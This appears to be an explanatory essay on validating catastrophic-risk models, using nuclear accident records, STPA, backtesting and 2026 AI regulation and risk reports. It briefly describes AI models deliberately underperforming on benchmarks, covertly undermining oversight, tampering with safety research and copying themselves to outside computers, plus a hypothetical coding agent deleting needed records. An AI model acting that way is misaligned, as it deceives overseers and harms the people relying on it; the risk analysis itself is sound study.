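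Doubt about an argument could also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues accepted this, but replied that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any alternative is higher. Most published estimates of AI risk are not tiny, so doubt can move them either way. For example, the coding agent's tree gives a 2% chance of permanent loss in a year. With a 30% chance that the tree is badly wrong, the estimate rises to 7.4% if the risk in that case is 20%, and falls to 1.4% if it is 0.1%.

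### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear power has an unusually long record for checking this kind of calculation. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts eight commercial reactors whose fuel had melted in 15,247 reactor-years, or one every 1,906 reactor-years. If the three reactors at Fukushima are counted as one accident, the rate is one every 2,541 reactor-years. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, collects other counts.

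| Reactors and accidents included | Accidents | One per |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors worldwide, with a broad list of accidents | 11 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Power reactors worldwide, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 2,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 5,000 |
| Boiling-water reactors with the same two containment types as Fukushima | 3 | 630 |
| American reactors | 1 | 3,840 |

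Whether a prediction looks wrong can depend on which accidents are counted. The NRC's goal is less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. At exactly that rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide in Raju's period would have been about 1.5, with about a 20% chance of three or more and only about a 0.5% chance of six or more. The three famous accidents are therefore no great surprise, but Raju lists six separate accidents by including smaller ones, such as the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969.

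Raju mainly disputed the predictions of reactor manufacturers, who expected their new designs to have one damaged core every 1.4 million to 10 million reactor-years. If every past reactor had been that safe, the chance of even one accident would have been about 1% at most. The accidents happened at older designs, so Raju tried to allow for this by assuming that safety had improved exponentially, and still found the predictions almost impossible to reconcile with the record. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturers' figures, though only the new reactors' own record could test them directly.

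Siu and colleagues objected to pooling reactors at all, because pooling treats them as identical and unchanging. Recent risk models of American plants gave an average of one damaged core in 20,000 reactor-years, with individual plants ranging from one in 10,000 to one in 250,000. At the average rate, the chance of at least one accident in the American record would have been about 17%, so Three Mile Island alone doesn't refute the estimates. The estimates also describe the plants after their owners had made improvements following the accident.

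The objection is reasonable, but it makes the risk models very hard to refute. If every plant is unique and its owners change it after each accident, no plant's record will ever be long enough to test its risk estimate. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) agreed that nobody can directly observe how prone a plant is to core damage. They argued that the calculated frequencies are too low because the calculation can't represent dependence between an initiating event and the barriers against it. At Fukushima, the tsunami that caused the accident also disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Raju calculated that if each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

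Other statistical studies suggest that the estimates are too low. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that risk models underestimate the frequency of nuclear events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) says that almost all such studies find underestimation. But most of these studies pool data from different reactors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

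Missing scenarios are one likely cause. Rasmussen's team gave only cursory attention to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and analysts built detailed fire models only afterwards. A French study later found that the risk during reactor shutdown could be comparable to the risk at full power, which led American analysts to examine shutdown risk too. According to Siu and colleagues, the published uncertainty ranges usually cover only uncertainty in the input numbers, not missing scenarios or doubts about the model's structure.

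### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the more basic objection that event trees and fault trees describe accidents mainly as chains of failures. In a system that relies on software, an accident can happen while every part does what its designers specified. Investigators think the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because the jolt of its unfolding legs produced a false touchdown signal and the software shut off the engines in mid-air, as it was programmed to do after touchdown.

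The coding agent could cause a similar accident. Suppose an engineer asks it to delete unused databases, and it deletes one that nobody has opened for six months. That database held the company's tax records, which people open once a year. The permission check allows the deletion because the agent has the authority to do it, and the monitor allows it because the command matches the request. The backup system then deletes its own copy, because its designers wanted the copies to match. Tests of each barrier against its specification would have found no fault.

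Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the information that each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst then asks whether it would be dangerous to:

- omit it
- take it at all
- take it too early, too late or in the wrong order
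- stop it too soon or continue it too long

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a controller might do any of these things. For the backup system, the analyst would notice that copying a deletion is dangerous if nobody has confirmed it, and that the system receives no information about whether anyone has. The company could prevent the loss by keeping deleted copies for a year.

The usual objection to STPA is that it finds scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Leveson doesn't see this as a great loss, because she considers probabilities for software and human decisions unreliable and would rather remove each danger through design. But a company that finds 30 dangers and can afford to fix five has to rank them, which usually requires at least a rough idea of their likelihood. The company could use STPA to find scenarios and then add them to an event tree. STPA can also miss scenarios,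 since its results depend on what the analyst puts in the diagram.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on developers not finding problems just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

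### Testing predictions against the past

In backtesting, an analyst gives a risk model only the information available at some past date, then compares its predictions with what happened next. For example, the coding agent's event tree predicts 100 destructive commands, ten misses by the permission check and two joint misses over five years, which exactly matches the company's logs. If the company didn't use the same logs to set the miss rates, the match is good evidence for the number of commands and moderate evidence for the miss rates.

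The engineers needed the backup only twice, so two successful restorations are very weak evidence that it is reliable. The chance that both would succeed is 90% if the backup fails 5% of the time, and still 56% if it fails 25% of the time. Ord and colleagues recommended testing a risk model's predictions about smaller, more common disasters. Passing such a test gives some confidence in the model's predictions about the rare disaster, but only if that disaster develops in the same way as the common ones.

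Cyberattacks are common enough for backtesting, but the records are poor. Jackson and colleagues warned in their workshop report that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Predictions about future attacks may be easier to check. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that each criminal group will launch substantially more attacks once AI models can solve nearly all of the BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues expected the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. They would have good reason to revise the risk model if no such increase appeared. Even if one did, they couldn't be sure that AI caused it, because criminals' methods change at the same time as AI models improve.

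### Testing the parts and the reviewers

Analysts who can't test a whole risk model can test its parts. The NRC compared the component failure rates in reactor risk models with operating records and found general agreement. According to Siu and colleagues, estimates for whole safety systems also agreed reasonably well with experience for four of the five types compared, and there were too few data to judge the fifth. These results support the numbers at individual branches, but they don't show that the tree has the right branches or that the failures are independent. For example, an accurate failure rate for one Fukushima generator would have been almost useless for estimating the chance of losing 12 in a flood.

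For AI, Jackson and colleagues suggested using trials in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Murray and colleagues wanted to publish their predictions before such trials, so that they couldn't change them afterwards. Predictions can fail this test. Before the laboratory trial with biology novices, forecasters expected 27% of those with AI to succeed, but only about 5% did. A risk model that used the forecast for that step would have overstated the step's probability about fivefold.

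Planting errors in a risk model tests whether its reviewers notice them. In SaferAI's test, the researchers inserted three false estimates and the reviewer objected to all of them. Three is a small sample, though, and a reviewer who notices only 37% of errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. One of the false estimates put the chance of gaining administrator rights at 90% instead of 70%, and the reviewer commented only that the figures felt a little high. A stronger test would use more errors and count how often the reviewer objected to sound estimates. It would also remove whole steps or barriers from the model, because a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong numbers may not notice that a step or barrier is missing.

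In sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies the inputs to see how much the result changes, which shows which errors matter. If doubling an input hardly affects the result, the company needn't worry much about its exact value. The workshop report also recommends checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A risk model can pass both checks and still be wrong if its structure is wrong. Varying the four numbers in the coding agent's tree would never reveal that unfamiliar databases make two barriers fail at once, so the analyst has to vary the structure as well.

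### Validity tests for Bayesian networks

There is often little data for checking Bayesian networks that rely on expert opinion. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) proposed a set of tests for these networks. They adapted seven kinds of validity from psychology, where researchers also judge measurements of things they can't observe directly.

| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit with established knowledge of the subject? |
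| Face | Do experts find its structure and numbers reasonable? |
| Content | Does it include the factors that matter? |
| Concurrent | Does part of it behave like the same part of another network? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble networks for similar problems? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from networks for different problems? |
| Predictive | Do its results match data, or change as expected in extreme cases? |

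Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a Bayesian network for phishing. It would fail the content test if an analyst used it to estimate total harm, because it has no node for the number of emails that attackers send. It could still pass a simple predictive test, in which the analyst sets the detection rate to 100% and checks that the chance of an employee opening a malicious email falls to zero.

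A network that fails one of these tests probably needs repair. Passing is less informative, because most of the tests compare the network with expert opinion or with other networks. If everyone in the field has overlooked the same factor, a network without it could pass nearly all the tests.

### Comparing risk models with different structures

The workshop participants broadly agreed that the field would need several risk models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, analysts can be more confident in the result, and if the answers differ, analysts can see which assumptions matter. The participants thought that agreement about which safeguard works best could be more useful than agreement about the size of the risk.

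The coding agent's event tree and Bayesian network can be compared this way. Suppose the company can afford either a better backup, which fails half as often, or a new monitor, which catches every destructive command in familiar contexts but misses 65% of them in unfamiliar ones. The event tree contains only the new monitor's average miss rate of 6.5%.

| Change | Losses a year, event tree | Losses a year, Bayesian network |
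|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Better backup | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| New monitor | 0.0065 | 0.036 |

The tree favours the monitor, while the network favours the backup. The results differ because the tree assumes that the permission check and the monitor fail independently, and averaging the results would hide this. The company could find out whether they do fail independently by testing both programs on unfamiliar databases.

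Weather forecasters often combine several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. The workshop report recommends considering this approach, but AI risk models have almost no record of predictions to base the weights on. Equal weights would be simple, but they would give a carelessly built model as much influence as a carefully built one.

Agreement between risk models is valuable only if they could have been wrong in different ways. In the one-in-a-million example, if a second argument reaches the same conclusion, also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent of the first's, the chance that both arguments fail is one in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both fail, the total risk falls from about 100 in a million to about two in a million. Ord and colleagues praised a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using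 separate arguments. One was that any black holes would evaporate. Another was that, if they didn't, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

AI risk models are seldom so independent. Two that rely on the same benchmark or the same experts may agree because they share an error. Murray and colleagues noted that two methods in their own comparisons could agree and both be wrong. For example, all their risk models could share an error if a benchmark score understated what an AI model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI model deliberately underperformed.

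### Are current estimates lower bounds?

The 22 experts at the workshop, whose conclusions Jackson and colleagues published in 2026, did not agree on how much validation is enough. Showing that a risk model of catastrophe is accurate requires seeing the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. The experts favoured partial checks and a record of every assumption and its evidence, so that analysts can see which assumptions new information has undermined. Most thought analysts should update a risk model when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates.

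They also concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk. Even in cybersecurity, analysts can model only a small share of the possible scenarios, and they have no agreed test of whether they have included enough. If the missing scenarios add to the risk, the total risk is higher than the sum of the risks from the modeled scenarios.

This reasoning is correct only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. Suppose those scenarios account for a share *c* of the true risk, and the analyst overestimates them by a factor of *k*. Then

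$$\frac{\text{estimated risk}}{\text{true risk}} = c \times k$$

If the true risk is $1 billion a year and the scenarios cover 40% of it, an accurate estimate for those scenarios would be $400 million a year. If the analyst's figures are three times what they should be, the estimate is $1.2 billion, which is above the true total even though the scenarios leave out most of the risk.

Errors of this size are plausible. Siu and colleagues noted that experts in early reactor studies guessed higher frequencies for initiating events than later statistics showed. In SaferAI's cyberattack models, every criminal has full use of an AI model and victims' defences stay unchanged, and both assumptions tend to raise the estimates. Adding scenarios together can also count the same criminals twice, if a gang gives up invoice fraud to take up ransomware.

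Leaving an attack route out of a model makes the estimate too low, but leaving out a barrier makes it too high. If an engineer reviews the coding agent's commands and stops half of the destructive ones that the monitor misses, an event tree without the engineer overstates the losses by a factor of two. The workshop report acknowledges that leaving out interactions between factors can also cause errors in both directions.

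"Lower bound" therefore fairly describes how many scenarios a risk model covers, but not necessarily the number it produces. To get a real lower bound, an analyst has to choose deliberately low values for every included scenario and give credit for every barrier that might work. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against small businesses, the 5th percentile, $9 million a year, would be a better candidate than the most likely value, $103 million, although it too depends on the simulated experts' ranges.

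## Using the results: risk thresholds, safeguards and the law

A company can use a risk model to rank safeguards, decide what to measure next, or judge whether the total risk is acceptable. The model is often good enough for the first two even when its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong.

### Ranking safeguards and choosing what to measure

Suppose again that losing the customer database would cost the company that owns the coding agent $20 million. At the event tree's estimate of 0.02 losses a year, the average cost would be $400,000 a year. The company could halve the backup's failure rate for $10,000 a year, or halve the monitor's miss rate for $40,000 a year. Either change would halve the expected losses, so improving the backup is the better purchase whether the agent issues 20 destructive commands a year or 200. The number of commands matters only in deciding whether an improvement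 is worth its price. With two commands a year, halving the losses would save $20,000 a year, which justifies improving the backup but not the monitor.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that ranking of this kind is a long-established use of risk analysis. The ranking can still be wrong if the model's structure is wrong. In the earlier comparison of two purchases, a new monitor ranked first in the event tree, but a better backup ranked first in the Bayesian network, where unfamiliar databases make both programs fail.

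The company can also use that disagreement to decide what to measure. If it thinks the two structures are equally likely, the backup is the safer choice, with an average of 0.0156 losses a year against 0.0211 for the monitor. A test that showed which structure was right would let the company choose the better product in either case, reducing the average to 0.0139. At $20 million a loss, that reduction is worth about $35,000 a year, so the company should pay no more than that for the test per year of use. Counting the agent's commands more accurately would not help with this decision, because the count affects both products equally.

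### Judging the total

Now suppose an insurer will cover the company only if it loses data less than 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. Errors no longer cancel, so the number of commands matters, as does every barrier, every shared cause of failure and every scenario that nobody thought to include.

The insurer also has to specify which result must be below the limit of 0.05. In the Monte Carlo simulation with independent uncertainties, the median was 0.02, well below the limit, but the mean was 0.049, only just below it. There was about a 25% chance that the true frequency was above the limit. When all the inputs were high or low together, the median didn't change, but the mean rose to 0.52, about ten times the limit. American nuclear regulators compare the mean with their benchmarks, so that choice is made in advance.

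Kaplan and Garrick warned that even a correct mean can hide a rare disaster. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion for large accidents. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. An AI risk limit of 1,000 expected deaths a year would permit a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing a billion people.

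### Limits for reactors and aircraft

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year applies to core damage at a single reactor. It isn't a limit on deaths or releases of radioactivity, since the containment building may keep the radioactivity in. If all of America's roughly 95 reactors were exactly at the benchmark, the country could expect about one damaged core a century.

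The Commission's underlying goals, adopted in 1986, concern health. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents, and a similar goal covers cancer. The frequency of core damage is easier to calculate, so staff use it as a stand-in, mainly when judging proposed changes. If a plant's owner wants to relax a maintenance schedule, for instance, staff will normally not consider an increase in that frequency of more than one in 100,000 per reactor-year. They will consider an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 if the plant's total is below one in 10,000.

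Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour applies only to individual catastrophic failure conditions in a large aircraft's systems, meaning failures that would probably kill many people and destroy the aircraft. It doesn't cover pilot error or bad weather. Regulators based it on past accident rates. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them.

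Aircraft designers must do more than calculate that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable. They must also show that no single failure can cause one, however improbable they calculate that failure to be. This requirement protects passengers from some errors in the calculation. It also matters because, as Littlewood and Strigini argued, nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion just by testing.

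To copy the method, AI developers would need an accident record and a reasonably complete list of failures to divide it among.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have mostly set thresholds for what an AI model can do, not for how likely it is to cause harm. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI research compared with the rate before AI assistance. That threshold is numerical, but it measures speed, and crossing it doesn't imply any particular probability of disaster.

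*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford about what should replace or supplement such thresholds. Capability tests are fairly simple to run and avoid uncertain estimates of likelihood and severity. But they can miss the danger from an AI model with an uneven mix of abilities, and they don't measure what would happen if safeguards failed. The memo recommends tiers based on expected harm, with safeguards chosen in advance for each tier. Caputo and colleagues thought numerical estimates would work best for cybersecurity, where people already record attacks and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where the error bars would be too wide, they preferred tiers based on scenarios, with capability tests as the fallback.

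Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggested a compromise. A company would first decide how much risk to tolerate, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions. The coding agent's owner could do this for its monitor. If it will tolerate 0.01 losses a year, and the other three numbers in the event tree are right, the highest acceptable miss rate *m* is given by

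$$20 \times 0.10 \times m \times 0.05 = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 10\%$$

Engineers can then check that each new monitor misses no more than 10% of destructive commands, without recalculating the whole risk. But they have to revise that limit when anything else changes. If a new version of the agent issued 40 destructive commands a year, the monitor could miss only 5% of them.

The Berkeley threshold network works in the other direction, from test results to a probability that an AI model has made cyberattacks intolerably dangerous.

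### What the laws require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit about risk modelling. It is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced AI models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 3.3 commits signatories to modelling each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues pointed out that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that specialists don't agree on what the state of the art is.

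Under Measure 3.4, developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may do so in numbers, words or both, and the Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. Measure 4.1 calls for deciding whether a risk is acceptable by using measurable tiers defined by an AI model's capabilities. Developers may add risk estimates to the definitions but don't have to.

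California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using AI models internally. The law defines a catastrophe partly by size, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For likelihood, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so it puts a number on the consequence in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet but not on the probability.

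New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act sets no maximum probability of catastrophe either.

So a developer can satisfy all three without calculating a numerical probability. SB 53 may even discourage developers from publishing one, because it requires them to follow their own frameworks. It would be easier to hold a developer to a promise to keep the annual risk below one in 10,000 than to a promise to keep it low.

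### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about catastrophic risk than the law requires. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) rates four risks in words. The company judged the risk of its AI models committing sabotage, and the risk of them helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, to be "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

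The few numbers in that discussion don't establish the absolute size of the risk. For example, Anthropic described sabotage as a priority if it could cause a relative increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. That could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5%, or a rise ten times as large, from 10% to 15%.

METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Much of it came from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded it.

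The size of such a survey matters more than the miscount, as the calculation in the rule of three shows. If ten people were a random sample of the staff and all answered "no", up to 26% of the staff could still think "yes", at 95% confidence. With nine answers, the bound would be 28%.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raises its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which an AI model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considered eight pathways to catastrophe, such as an AI model tampering with safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It separated misalignment it knew about from misalignment it might have missed, and asked how much harm each could do and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. This resembles an event tree that uses verbal likelihoods instead of numerical probabilities. For instance, Anthropic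 thought it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment across a wide range of situations without Anthropic knowing. If they did, it was "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the AI models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed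 or redacted the review but removed nothing.

Anthropic's overall ratings and METR's overall conclusion are both expressed in words, not numbers. People can agree on a word and mean very different things by it. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His team had agreed in 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

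### What a quantified model would have added

If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would contain it, the chance of severe hidden misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is 0.4%. If the phrases mean 5% and 50%, it is 2.5%. Without numbers, readers can't tell whether Anthropic and METR agreed on the size of the risk or only on describing it as "low".

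They would also have forced Anthropic to state how its claims depend on one another. Its first claim is that its AI models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected. Several later claims rely on this one, because if an AI model can hide what it is doing, clean test results are less reassuring and monitoring is less likely to work.

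Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model has such capabilities, with these invented figures for what follows:

| Covert capabilities | Hidden misalignment | Safeguards fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (10%) | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| No (90%) | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Average | 2.9% | 26% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the two averages, as if they were independent, gives 0.75%. The correct figure is 1.8%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the case where the first claim is false. If the real figures were similar, Anthropic would learn more from testing for covert capabilities than from improving any other estimate.

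METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes a report of low risk weaker evidence. For example, a reader might initially think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, then by Bayes' theorem the report should reduce the reader's estimate only to 7.6%. If Anthropic would report "low" only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall to 1.2%.

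A quantitative estimate could also have included the chance that a barrier stops working unnoticed. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse led Anthropic to revise its earlier rating for known weapons. To estimate the gap's effect, an analyst would need to know how much traffic it affected. If a faulty setting let one in ten of the coding agent's commands skip the monitor, the monitor's overall miss rate would be 28% instead of 20%, and the company would lose data 40% more often. An analyst who had measured the monitor only while it was running would have estimated 20%.

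### What a single number would have obscured

METR's most useful finding was why it thought the risk was low. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI model to be capable of causing it and safeguards to fail. One company's model has a 1% chance of being capable and a 50% chance of its safeguards failing, while another's has a 50% chance of being capable and a 1% chance of its safeguards failing. Both companies' total risk is 0.5%. If each company's next model has a 50% chance of being capable, the first company's risk rises to 25% while the second's stays at 0.5%. The companies would have to publish both factors to show this difference, because the totals alone would make them look equally safe.

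A risk estimate can't replace a capability threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

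### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Supporters of numerical limits want claims that outsiders can check. If a developer puts a safeguard's failure rate at 5%, an auditor can ask for the tests, rerun them and compare the figure with a competitor's. Numbers can also be added up, unlike ratings such as "low". This matters because, as Caputo and colleagues noted, society accepts the risk from all AI companies together, while most scrutiny falls on individual ones. If five companies each impose an independent 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe, the total is about 0.5% a year.

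Critics reply that a limit gives the analyst a number to aim for. Suppose a regulator allowed the coding agent's owner at most 0.015 losses a year, and the event tree gave 0.02. The analyst could lower the assumed miss rate of the monitor from 20% to 18% and the assumed failure rate of the backup from 5% to 4%. The estimate would fall to 0.0144, and the owner would comply without having improved either safeguard. Both changes would be easy to defend, because the results of a small test are consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

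Companies can adjust verbal ratings as easily as numbers, and the adjustments are harder to detect. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence in August could still have supported "very low", so the choice between two adjacent ratings was partly a matter of judgement. If a company changes a numerical estimate from 5% to 4%, an auditor can see the change and ask why. A regulator could make adjustment harder by requiring companies to commit to their inputs before calculating the total, or by having someone else supply the inputs. Caputo and colleagues suggested that government AI safety institutes provide information about attackers and their targets, which developers are badly placed to estimate.

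The problem of false precision is harder to solve. A limit of one in 10,000 is of little use if an honest estimate runs from one in a million to one in 100. The regulator could require the top of the range to meet the limit, but that might rule out every advanced AI model. It could apply the limit to the median instead, but that would ignore the cases that contribute most of the risk. For loss of control, experts disagree about the structure of the risk model as well as the numbers, so whether an AI model met the limit would depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions. For common cyberattacks, a regulator could check some of the predictions and tighten the limit as the estimates improved.

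### Who decides what is tolerable

No calculation can determine how much risk people should accept. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance treats an annual risk of death of about one in 1,000 as the most that is tolerable for workers, and about one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The tenfold difference reflects a view about fairness, since a death at work is no less serious than any other.

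Anthropic made such a judgement in February, concluding that its AI development passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the risks were low and staying in business lets it do things it considers beneficial. Caputo and colleagues agreed that benefits belong in the decision, but thought nobody could yet measure them well enough to compare them properly with the risks. The people who might be harmed also had no say in how much weight to give the benefits.

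The choice of baseline is also political. Anthropic considers both the risk it adds on top of other developers' risk and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. If ten companies release equally dangerous AI models, each can argue that it adds little risk because the other nine would have released theirs anyway, even when nobody would have accepted the combined risk.

Caputo and colleagues observed that, without regulation, AI companies are setting the acceptable level of risk themselves. They mentioned that a public decision could start from surveys of the people affected or studies of the risks people already accept in daily life, but left open how society should make that decision.
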